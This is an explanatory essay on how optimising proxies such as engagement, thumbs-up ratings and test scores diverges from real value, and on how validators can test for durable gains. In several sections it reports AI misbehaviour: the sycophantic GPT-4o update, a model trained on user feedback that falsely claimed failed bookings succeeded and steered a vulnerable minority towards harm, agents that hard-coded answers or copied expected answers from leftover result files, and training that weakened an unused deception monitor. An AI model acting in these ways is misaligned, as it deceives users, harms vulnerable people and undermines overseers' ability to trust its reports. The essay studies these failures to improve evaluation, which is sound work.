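The owners can measure items per visit but not welfare. Visits can lengthen from five items to six because the app holds real interest for longer or because it becomes more moreish, so the owners can't tell from session length alone whether they have helped their readers. If they keep raising *p*, visits get longer until readers gain almost nothing from them, and then the readers quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* varies, the value of *p* that maximises engagement leaves the user with no welfare.

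Moreishness can sometimes accompany a benefit to readers, because lively writing can also be more valuable. Suppose that *v* = 1.5 + *p*. As *p* rises from zero, welfare climbs from 2.5 to about 4.0 while visits lengthen from 5 items to 6.2. Welfare then falls, reaching zero when visits are 11.9 items long. The owners count items perfectly, so this overoptimisation involves no measurement error. To serve readers best, they would have to accept visits about half as long as the longest they could get.

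Engagement can be misleading even when users have no impulsive side. For instance, a platform might offer a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. However, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if nothing on the platform is very moreish and every item has about the same value.

### Scores that change the people behind them

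In that model, users' tastes stay the same however long they use the platform. The recommender simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in which the algorithm that looked best in testing served users very badly, drops this assumption. Each recommended item is just a number, and the user starts with a taste of 0.2. After *t* items, the user's taste is

(0.2*a* + sum of the items so far)/(*a* + *t*)

where *a* is how firmly the user holds to the original taste. At each step the user says whether the next item should be higher or lower, and the algorithm moves in that direction. The candidate algorithms differ only in the size of their steps, which shrink over time. The designers choose between them by assuming *a* = 50, but for real users *a* = 5.

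If the first ten items average 0.5, the designers expect the user's taste to have moved to 0.25, but it has moved to 0.4. From then on, each answer partly reflects what the algorithm showed earlier, and a step size suited to a user with steady tastes is wrong for this user.

The simulation's scoring rule probably exaggerates the damage. Satisfaction in each round is 1/(0.00001 + gap²), where the gap is the distance between the item and the user's current taste. An exact match scores 100,000 and a miss of 0.1 scores about 100, so a few near-perfect rounds can decide the total. Users also count as satisfied if the algorithm has changed their taste and then catered to it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the more general point that a test on fixed past data can't show how an algorithm will perform once it has changed its users. They do not offer the simulation's result as compelling evidence about real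 recommenders.

If a feed favours angry posts, people who want an audience have a reason to write more of them, and readers who switch to a chronological feed will then see more anger too. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) notes that comparing two feeds at a single point in time can't capture this effect. The evidence for lasting changes in users is weak. The paper cites experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility over periods of up to three months, though those experiments also could not detect changes in what people post.

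### What Twitter's feed selected

Milli and colleagues tested the gap between engagement and stated preferences on Twitter in February 2023. The site ranked its main feed by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent lingering on a tweet. The researchers recruited 806 users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from that feed. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Compared with the chronological feed, and measured in standard deviations, the engagement feed had these effects:

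| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the site. But people said they wanted the tweets it showed them only slightly more, and they said they wanted the political tweets less. A validator who looked only at the average over all tweets would have missed the decline for political tweets.

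One of the researchers' preregistered predictions was wrong. They expected the engagement feed to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test for whatever brings people back. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each person rated highest out of roughly twenty. It contained less anger and less partisanship than the engagement feed, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A variant that broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones had much less hostile content and no extra tilt towards the reader's own side.

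Ranking by stated preferences may be able to do more than the third feed showed, because that feed drew on only twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Thumbs up for a chatbot

Chatbot developers can also collect engagement and approval scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), groups sycophancy with wordiness, excessive politeness and formatting tricks as surface features that a model can produce more easily than a better answer.

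On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Several changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

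The update did well in automated evaluations before release, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test (a comparison in which some users get the new version) seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation tracked sycophancy, and the company released it. The company's A/B tests include thumbs ratings, which training had already optimised for, so they were not a fully independent check.

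OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither statement gives a figure for how much the thumbs signal contributed, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effect of user ratings in isolation by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user asked for a travel booking but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Admitting the error tended to get a thumbs down, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked for something like therapy and rewarded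 the model for supporting their harmful habits, so it learned to encourage those habits.

In a further experiment, only 2 percent of the therapy users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and gave harmful answers only to them, while everyone else got ordinary advice. A validator who read 100 random conversations would have a 13 percent chance of seeing none with such a user. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem, because the model scored the same as before training.

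The remedies worked only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75 percent of the training data, and the model still encouraged harmful habits, though its benchmark scores improved. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

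Language models played all the users, following prompts the researchers wrote. The experiments therefore show that a small minority of users who reward harmful advice may be enough, but they don't measure how many real people would reward it.

### Competing for customers, votes and readers

A business might train a model directly on the messages that win over an audience. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this with two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people who chose between two messages, and El and Zou trained each model on the winners. The table gives results for a version of the training in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate model, GPT-4o, judged whether messages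 were harmful.

| Task and harm | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
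| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The 188.6 percent increase in disinformation reported in the paper's abstract refers to Qwen's social media posts. With 1,024 test articles, that is a rise from about 17 false posts to 49. Llama's 14 percent increase in misrepresentation is only about three more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. The abstract pairs this 14 percent increase with a 6.3 percent gain in sales, but the two figures come from different versions of the training.

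El and Zou compared five kinds of harm across two models and two versions of the training. Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. In the other two, disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell while engagement rose, so training for approval doesn't always make models less truthful.

The gain in approval also held with human participants, who chose the trained Llama's sales pitch over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent.

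### Is approval the main cause of flattery?

Two papers from late 2026 suggest that approval scores only partly explain sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models, using copies their developers had published from each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already present once the models had learned to imitate example answers, before preference training began. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the larger increases, from 82 to 94 percent on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came after preference training, during a stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

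*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that matching a user's views is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying. They graded answers in three human preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two more often than the less agreeable, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and these margins were often largest where agreement was appropriate.

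Raters' preference for agreeable answers depended heavily on who they were and what they were asked to do. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they like, the more agreeable answer to mistaken claims about morals or relationships led by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which recruits raters from five countries to study diverse values, it trailed by 2.3 points.

These results don't show that thumbs ratings are harmless. The models Yang and colleagues studied learned from fixed sets of preferences, whereas a deployed chatbot can learn repeatedly from its own users, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. But if the summariser starts to flatter its readers, its owners can't assume that the thumbs ratings are responsible. To find out, they need to run the same test on a copy saved before they added the ratings.

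A judging model's instructions can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against grading rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained on rubrics that de-emphasised those values. They had picked values that were likely to have this effect. When values were chosen at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. Without any training, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models.

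### What a better score costs

Engagement is still evidence of value, and what people say they want can also mislead. Twitter's users slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, and ranking by their stated preferences removed many of the views they disagreed with. Satisfaction surveys also produce far less data than clicks do. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest using surveys to find out when to trust engagement, instead of optimising the survey answers directly. If changes that lengthen visits tend to lower satisfaction, the owners should give session length less weight.

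Surveys can also reveal how moreish an app is. If readers say they wanted five summaries but actually read six, the extra one implies that *p*/(1 − *p*) = 1, so *p* is 0.5. The owners should not simply minimise unwanted reading, though, because it would also fall to zero if nobody opened the app.

Another approach is to show people things they might not choose at first. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, in *On the Perils of Optimizing the Measurable*, analyse a recommender that offers two items at a time. Everyone moderately likes the popular items, while a niche item appeals strongly to a few people and mildly annoys the rest. Engagement counts a choice the same however much the user enjoys it. If the enthusiasts are rare enough, showing only popular items maximises engagement. A policy that starts with a varied selection and then adapts to each user nearly maximises both engagement and welfare,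 provided that future visits are given enough weight.

Learning who likes niche items lowers engagement at first. Suppose a popular item is worth 1 to everyone, and a niche item is worth 19 to one reader in 20 and −1 to the others. Under the model's rule for how people choose, 84 percent of readers pick something when the app offers two popular items, but only 77 percent do when it replaces one of them with the niche item. If the app could identify the enthusiasts from that one offer, and from then on showed the niche item only to them, average welfare would be 46 percent higher than with popular items alone. Engagement would be less than one percentage point higher, so it would take about ten more visits to make up for the initial drop. Besbes and colleagues' result is theoretical, and a real app would need more than one offer to tell enthusiasts from readers who chose the niche item by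 chance.

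## Testing whether a gain lasts

A two-week test would misjudge a change whose effect later reverses. An app that shows niche items may lose visits at first and regain them once it has learned who likes what, while another app's early gain in visits may be gone by spring. A validator therefore needs to measure a gain's durability, which is how much of it remains after time has passed or the intervention has ended.

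Some real gains exist only while the intervention runs. Glasses improve people's sight only while they wear them, and if the summariser's owners go back to the old program, the invented figures will return. The test for such gains is whether they last as long as the intervention stays in use. Removing the intervention is a useful test when the owners think they have changed the people, for instance by teaching them something or earning their trust.

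### Four groups of readers

Suppose the owners have a new version of the summariser and want to know whether it makes people more inclined to open the app. They randomly assign readers to four groups and run the test for four months. The visit figures in this table are invented.

| Group | Months 1 to 3 | Month 4 | Visits per week in month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Old version | Old version | 4.00 |
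| Late | Old version | New version | 4.32 |
| Removed | New version | Old version | 3.90 |
| Kept | New version | New version | 4.20 |

The Never group is a holdout, a random set of people who go without the new version long after others have it. They are chosen at random because keen readers would otherwise choose the new version, and its owners would credit it with results that came from those readers' keenness.

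Most owners would compare Kept with Never and report a gain of 0.20 visits, or 5 percent. That figure combines the new version's effect today with the effect of three months' exposure on readers.

The difference between Removed and Never measures the lasting change, because both groups use the old version in month 4 and differ only in their histories. It is −0.10, which means that three months of the new version left people less inclined to visit. The difference between Kept and Removed measures the live effect, because those groups have the same history and differ only in the version they use in month 4. It is +0.30, and the two differences add up to the 0.20 that the owners would have reported.

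The Late group shows how people respond when the new version is still new to them, a gain of 0.32 over the Never group. Kept readers visit 0.12 less often than Late readers although both use the new version, which is a second sign of wear. This sign is useful because neither group has lost the feature, whereas annoyance at losing it could by itself push the Removed group below the Never group for a while.

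Owners usually keep the holdout small so that few people miss a real improvement, but this makes the estimated difference less precise. With 5 percent of readers held out, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 times what an even split of the same readers would give.

### Reading a lift that decays

Suppose a new version raises visits by 6 percent at launch, and the lift then decays towards 1 percent with a time constant of four weeks. After *t* weeks it is

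lift = 1 + 5e^(−*t*/4) percent

so the temporary part shrinks to 37 percent of its size every four weeks.

| Weeks since launch | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift (percent) | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Owners who stop the test at week two measure a gain of 4.0 percent, four times the lasting gain. If they average over both weeks instead, they get 4.9 percent.

A confidence interval doesn't correct this, because it allows for chance variation among readers in week two but not for the difference between week two and next year. If the week-two reading has a standard error of 1 point, the 95 percent interval runs from about 2.1 to 6.0 percent and excludes the lasting value. With four times as many readers, it would run from about 3.1 to 5.0 percent.

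At week 12 the same standard error gives an interval from −0.7 to 3.2 percent, so the owners can't tell the lift from zero. It would also be wrong to conclude that the lift has vanished. A test sized to detect the launch effect can easily be too small to detect the part that lasts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a lasting lift of 1 percent, the owners would need nearly eight times as many readers.

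It is tempting to work out the lasting value early by fitting a curve. In an exponential decay, the temporary part shrinks by the same factor over equal intervals, so readings at weeks 0, 2 and 4 are enough in principle:

lasting value = (*y*₀*y*₄ − *y*₂²)/(*y*₀ + *y*₄ − 2*y*₂)

With exact readings, this gives a forecast of 1 percent. If chance moves the week-four reading from 2.8 to 2.5, the forecast becomes about −3 percent, and if chance moves it to 3.2, the forecast becomes 2.6 percent. Errors of about a third of a point make the forecast useless, so the owners have to keep the test running.

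Effects can also start out negative and improve. Facebook's data scientists describe in *Analytics at Meta* (2023) a year-long experiment that sent some users only a few notifications. Usage fell at first but slowly recovered, and by the end of the year these people were using Facebook more. If Facebook had judged the experiment after two weeks, it would have kept sending them more notifications.

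### Learned ad blindness

The Removed group in the example follows a method that Google's search advertising team developed to measure ad blindness (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). Ad blindness is the tendency of people who have seen poor ads to stop clicking on ads. People who have seen good ads may click more, which the team calls sightedness. Blindness can reverse the result of a short test. If a site shows 10 percent more ads, it may earn 10 percent more at first. If its visitors then become 12 percent less willing to click, it earns about 97 percent of what it did before (1.10 × 0.88 ≈ 0.97).

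Hohnhold and colleagues found that they couldn't measure ad blindness by running an ordinary test for months and watching the gap between the groups change. The immediate effect of an ad change varies with the season and with every other update to the system, and even small variations can swamp the slow change in people. The team tried to adjust for these variations with statistical models and found it practically impossible.

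The revised design includes a post-period after the treatment, when both groups get the same ads again. Any remaining difference in clicking comes from what the groups saw earlier. A similar period before the treatment confirms that the groups started out alike.

But this method gives no result until the treatment ends, often after several months. So the team added a version of the Late group that they renew every day. Each morning, in effect, they draw a new random sample from a large pool of people who nearly always see the old ads, and show that sample the new ads for that day only. The long-term group has been seeing the new ads for weeks, so the difference between the two groups on any day measures how much the long-term group has learned so far.

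After each of ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at about the same rate. This gives the decay formula above some support, but only for groups of people and clicks on search ads. Whether willingness rose or fell depended on quality. According to the team's conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the relevance of earlier ads and the quality of the pages they linked to drove blindness.

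Google used the results to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited.

One weakness of the method is that it tracks people through browser cookies, small files that identify a returning browser, so anyone who deletes their cookies drops out. Those who remain might differ between the groups for reasons unrelated to learning. Hohnhold and colleagues answer that lost cookies are unlikely to explain the results, because larger doses of a treatment had larger effects, comparisons where they expected no effect showed none, and ad quality predicted the results.

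### A sleep reminder that kept people up

A comparison made after an intervention ends can show that an effect lasted, but the lasting change need not be in how people think. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022 the platform had 28 celebrities record clips of under thirty seconds, most of them friendly appeals to put the phone down and go to sleep. For eight days, between one and five in the morning, it ranked these clips slightly higher for a random 10 percent of users. The boost stopped for each user once one clip had appeared.

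Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 users from the boosted group and 100,000 from the rest. About 18.5 percent of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 percent of the others. The campaign was meant to reduce use at night, but night use rose, so judging the campaign by its reach would have made it look like a success.

| Period | Total use | Use between 1 and 5 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
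| Campaign week | +2.1% | +13.8% |
| Weeks 1 to 6 afterwards | +0.8% to +1.0% | +3.6% to +6.9% |
| Week 8 afterwards | No clear difference | +3.6% |

The range for night use covers all eight weeks after the campaign. A single exponential doesn't fit the night figures. Exponential decay from 13.8 to 3.6 percent over eight weeks would have left the lift at nearly 12 percent after the first week, but it had already fallen to 6.9 percent or less. One effect seems to have ended with the campaign, while a smaller one lingered.

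The increase is unlikely to be chance. The standard errors for the campaign week treat each user's eight days as separate observations, which makes them too small if each user behaves similarly from day to day. But even if every user's eight days were identical, the rise in total use would be more than four standard errors from zero. The size of the increase is harder to believe. If the whole effect came through the extra reminders, each reminder raised its viewer's night use by about 93 percent that week, which is a lot for one short clip among about 400 videos a day.

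Luo and colleagues think the part of the gain that lasted came mostly from a change in the recommender. In their account, it had shown some people too little celebrity entertainment to estimate whether they liked it, and it adjusted once the boosted clips supplied that information. For eight weeks afterwards, the boosted group's feeds contained relatively more videos about games (up 3.9 percent), anime and sport, and fewer about books (down 2.4 percent). The categories that gained most tended to be ones that fans of celebrity videos already watched. There was no effect on live broadcasts, which a separate system handles.

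The users may also have changed. They became more likely to watch whatever the app recommended in almost every category, and Luo and colleagues can't fully rule out that the clips had strengthened people's attachment to the platform. If users' tastes had shifted towards games first, a recommender that follows its users would have shifted too. To separate the explanations, the platform could have restored the pre-campaign preference records for a random half of each group. If the difference then disappeared in that half, it would have come from the records rather than from a change in the users.

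The summariser test would have the same complication if the app learned from readers during the test. Readers taken off the new version would get the old summaries back, but their selection of articles would still be shaped by three months of the new version. The owners should either reset that selection or describe the result as a lasting change in the readers and the recommender together.

### Predicting the late result from early signs

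An alternative to waiting five months for every decision is to use a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome. For example, doctors may use blood pressure to predict heart attacks.

Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, looked for surrogates on a platform with billions of users. Their late outcome was whether an occasional visitor became a frequent one. Of two million occasional visitors, only 2.3 percent did so within five months. In a ten-month sample, those who did took 15 weeks on average, and their paths varied widely. A recommender can't learn much from an event this rare, this late and this loosely tied to any single recommendation.

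The researchers therefore measured what people did in the meantime. In two-week blocks, they recorded how many topics each person chose, how often people finished what they started, whether they returned to the same topics, and how soon they came back to each part of the site. Some of these patterns predicted who would visit more often five months later, even among people who had started at the same frequency. The researchers then rewarded a recommender for encouraging the patterns, and in live experiments long-term experience, which they define as visiting, improved. Because visiting is still a kind of engagement, this is evidence that the patterns predicted a later score, but only indirect evidence that people were better off.

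A surrogate can replace the late outcome if the intervention affects that outcome only by way of the surrogate. With *T* for the version a reader gets, *S* for the surrogate and *Y* for the late outcome, this surrogacy assumption is

P(*Y* | *S*, *T*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

Once the owners know a reader's value on the surrogate, knowing which version that reader had must not improve their forecast of *Y*. The link between *S* and *Y* must also be the same in the new test as in the older data they learned it from.

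Optimising the surrogate tends to break the assumption. Suppose that 20 percent of readers read about at least five topics a week. Of these wide readers, 30 percent stay for at least five months, compared with 10 percent of the others, so 14 percent stay overall. A new version raises the share of wide readers to 40 percent, so the owners forecast that 18 percent will stay.

But the new version increased the number of wide readers by inserting an article on an unrelated topic after every third summary. People read these articles because they came next, so reading them doesn't indicate interest in the app. The added wide readers still stay at their old rate of 10 percent, which leaves the overall rate at 14 percent and lowers the rate among all wide readers from 30 to 20 percent. Reading five topics a week now predicts a different chance of staying in each version, which violates the assumption.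 Owners who keep a holdout to the end can check for this by comparing the share of readers who stay in each version among those with the same surrogate value.

Some surrogates improve at first when the product gets worse. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. People have to search more often to find what they want, so the engine's share of searches rises until they give up on it.

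Hohnhold and colleagues on Google's ad team fitted a surrogate model that predicts learned blindness from short-term measures of ad quality, with a completed long-term experiment as each data point. This is better evidence than a correlation across users because it shows what happened when Google changed the ads, whereas a correlation may only reflect that keen users behave differently. The data set was tiny, since each point took about three months. Several of the experiments also tested similar changes, so a model could appear to predict new cases when it had been fitted to near copies of them. The team found changes to the page's design much harder to predict than changes to the ads, and a surrogate fitted to one kind of change shouldn't be trusted for another.

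### Test scores that vanish the next year

The best-measured human case comes from Chicago's public schools. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt examined the answers of every pupil in grades 3 to 8 who took the city's standard test between 1993 and 2000. They suspected that some teachers or administrators were altering answer sheets or giving pupils the answers. Altering a sheet is wireheading, and it teaches the pupils nothing, so the extra marks should disappear a year later, when the pupils take the test with a different teacher.

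In one suspect class, pupils gained 1.7 grade equivalents in a year, where a typical pupil gains 1.0, and the next year their scores went down on average. To find such classes, Jacob and Levitt ranked every class by its average gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and computed

(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

where next year's rank follows the same children into their new classes. A class that goes from the 95th percentile to the 5th scores 1.81 out of a possible 2. One that goes from the 95th to the 50th, as a class with a good teacher might, scores 1.15.

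A drop alone would convict honest teachers, since part of any exceptional year is luck and luck doesn't repeat. So Jacob and Levitt also looked for four oddities in the answers:

- a block of consecutive questions on which many pupils gave identical answers
- unusually similar answers across the whole test
- similarity concentrated on a few questions
- pupils who missed easy questions but got hard ones right

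They compared each pupil's answers with those of pupils with similar past scores and backgrounds, so ten bright children who all got the first five questions right would not look strange.

Across most classes, odd answers and a rise followed by a fall in scores were almost unrelated. Above roughly the 90th percentile for odd answers, the rise and fall suddenly became much more common. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating and estimated that it occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of classes a year. When they tested their method on answer sheets they had altered themselves, it missed many cases of moderate cheating.

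In 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of the Chicago school system, invited Jacob and Levitt to choose classes for retesting. They explain in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002) that the following year's scores did not exist yet, so they had to rely on odd answers and the size of the current gain. They had money to retest at most 120 classes, although they believed about 200 cheated each year. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* gives the final count as 117. Of these, 51 had odd answers and large gains, 21 had odd answers only, and 4 were the subject of anonymous tips. The other 41 were controls, some with large gains but ordinary answers and some picked at random.

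Three to four weeks after the first test, trained staff gave these classes a different version and guarded the answer sheets closely. Scores fell sharply in the suspect classes. The classes with large gains but ordinary answers kept almost all of their gains, and so did the randomly chosen classes. The school system opened investigations into 29 classrooms. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which it had disciplined anybody for cheating on this test.

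The retest works like the Removed group because it takes away the opportunity to cheat and leaves the children as they were. It is also less affected by luck and forgetting than the following year's test, because little real learning disappears in a month. The controls rule out the possibility that a guarded retest lowers everybody's scores.

A retest would not catch a teacher who had drilled the class on the kinds of question the test favours, because the drilling would help on the new version too. Detecting this requires a different measure of the same skills. Jacob and Levitt cite studies in which much of the gain under high-stakes testing did not carry over to other tests of those skills.

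### Giving code time to fail

For a coding agent, the next change to the program tests whether a gain lasts. If the agent hard-codes the expected answers, its code passes today's tests but fails when a colleague changes the inputs. The program's owners can measure this by tracking each accepted change for, say, 90 days and recording whether anyone has to undo or repair it.

Teams testing whether an agent's code lasts need to compare it with engineers' own code, which also needs repairs. They also have to assign the tasks at random. If engineers give the agent only throwaway scripts, its code will survive because nobody ever goes back to it. Teams should compare changes at the same age, since last week's code has had little time to fail.

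Such a study has to be fairly large. Suppose 90 percent of the engineers' changes survive and 85 percent of the agent's do. With 200 tasks each, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1.5 to 11.5 points, which includes zero. The study would need nearly 700 tasks each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap.

Survival is also a poor reward. Code can last for years because it is so tangled that nobody dares change it, and an agent trained on survival might learn to write such code.

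### Why fading is not proof

Real gains can fade even when nobody is gaming the metric. Readers try a new feature because it is new, then use it less as the novelty wears off. A rival copies a good idea, which removes the advantage over that rival but leaves readers better off than before. In a long test, the holdout group may improve too. Luo and colleagues note that their platform trained a shared recommender on all users' behaviour, so what it learned from boosted users could change other users' feeds and shrink the measured difference.

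Gaming can also last. If the summariser overwrites its own grades, they will still be perfect in a year, and it will pass a durability test that uses them. The owners have to follow a reference measure over time, or block access to the grade file and see whether the score falls, as the guarded retests did. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the late-night viewing lasted for two months, although the campaign was meant to have the opposite effect.

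A validator should worry more about a fading gain when genuine gains rarely fade in the same setting. Suppose one gain in five comes from gaming, and 80 percent of gamed gains and 40 percent of genuine ones fade within a year. A gain that fades then has a one in three chance of having come from gaming, while one that lasts still has about an 8 percent chance.

If the gain also came with a second sign, such as a pattern of answers ten times as common in gamed cases as in honest ones, the chance of gaming rises from one in three to five in six. This calculation is valid only if the two signs are unrelated within each kind of case. Otherwise, the validator counts the same evidence twice. Jacob and Levitt could combine odd answers and fading gains because these were almost unrelated in classes that were unlikely to have cheated.

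## Testing whether a gain shows up on a second measure

Gains from gaming a metric can last too, so a validator should also check whether a gain appears on a reference measure. Two measures of the same work can differ widely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44 percent of them, according to an outside check.

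### Choosing the reference measure

A good reference measure is close to the goal, out of the loop's reach, and wrong about different things from the proxy.

People can easily misjudge how close a measure is to the goal. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted only citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50 to 7.2 percent, mainly because it stopped giving answers. Before training, 90 percent of its responses contained an answer in the required form, and afterwards only 10.9 percent did.

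Sahoo and Shenk used a reference score during training that gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The percentages above imply that this score averaged about +0.10 before training and +0.04 after, so it fell only slightly despite the collapse. It gives a model that guesses on every question about the same mark as one that never answers. The share of right answers was a much better reference.

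Keeping a measure out of the loop's reach takes care. In early runs that Wahi (2026) describes in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents reviewing contracts found old result files in their workspace and copied the expected answers. They scored 47 out of 47, while the same system scored 68.1 percent in a clean environment without tools. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this kind of cheating "solution contamination". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two precautions against it, testing each finished patch in a separate environment from the one the agent had worked in and deleting any later history from the code repository that could reveal the solution.

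Keeping the second measure out of training may still not be enough. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports preliminary experiments in which training against one monitor sometimes made a different deception detector less effective, even though the training never used that detector.

The third requirement, that the two measures make unrelated mistakes, is the hardest to verify. Suppose the grader approves 20 percent of bad summaries, and so does a second check. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4 percent of bad summaries pass both, but if both tend to approve bad summaries written in a confident tone, that share can be as high as 20 percent.

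Sahoo and Shenk ran into this problem twice. To detect gaming, they designed a score for how lawyerly an answer looks. But the score depended almost entirely on length, which the reward also favoured, so it rose to its maximum and no longer distinguished between answers. They also checked whether the model's citations had a plausible form. All 12 case names they extracted from one set of answers passed, including "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case Bowers v. Hardwick. Only a search of a case database could show which of them exist.

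Wahi points out in a follow-up paper that new test cases and new judges provide different kinds of independence. Scoring new cases with the old judge can reveal memorised answers, but it won't reveal a trick that works on that judge in every case. Using a new judge can reveal the trick, but may not reveal the memorising if the judge scores only the old cases.

New cases that closely resemble the training cases are also a weak test. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on a benchmark's training set did nearly as well on its test set as models trained directly on the test set. The test set therefore could not show how well a method generalises, and the methods struggled when the researchers changed the difficulty or kind of problem.

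Validators mostly choose between three kinds of reference measure.

| Reference measure | Cost | Independence from the proxy | Common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Low once somebody has written them | Often modest, since the same people tend to write both sets | They share the visible tests' blind spots |
| Blind human review | High, because it uses expert time | Better, unless reviewers like what the raters liked | Samples are small |
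| Delayed outcomes, such as later corrections | Little work but a long wait | High, until the owners start rewarding them | Many other things affect them |

Review is blind when the reviewers don't know which version produced which piece of work. For the summariser, an editor would read old and new summaries of the same articles in random order. The owners could run hidden tests on every version and save blind review, which takes more work, for versions they are about to release. Months later, delayed outcomes would show whether the earlier checks had been right.

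### Counting the tasks on which two tests disagree

Suppose a team has optimised a coding agent against visible tests and now also runs hidden tests on 200 tasks. The agent passes both sets on 116 tasks and fails both on 36. It passes only the visible tests on 44 tasks and only the hidden ones on 4. Its pass rates are therefore 80 percent and 60 percent, and

gap = (44 − 4)/200 = 20 points

Because both sets of tests judge the same work, the validator should use a paired calculation. With *b* tasks passing only the visible tests, *c* passing only the hidden ones and *n* tasks in all, the standard error is

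√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n* = √(48 − 8)/200 ≈ 3.2 points

and the 95 percent interval runs from about 14 to 26 points. Treating the two pass rates as if they came from different tasks would widen it to between 11 and 29. If the tests disagreed only by chance, each of the 48 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split as uneven as 44 to 4 would turn up about once in 660 million tries.

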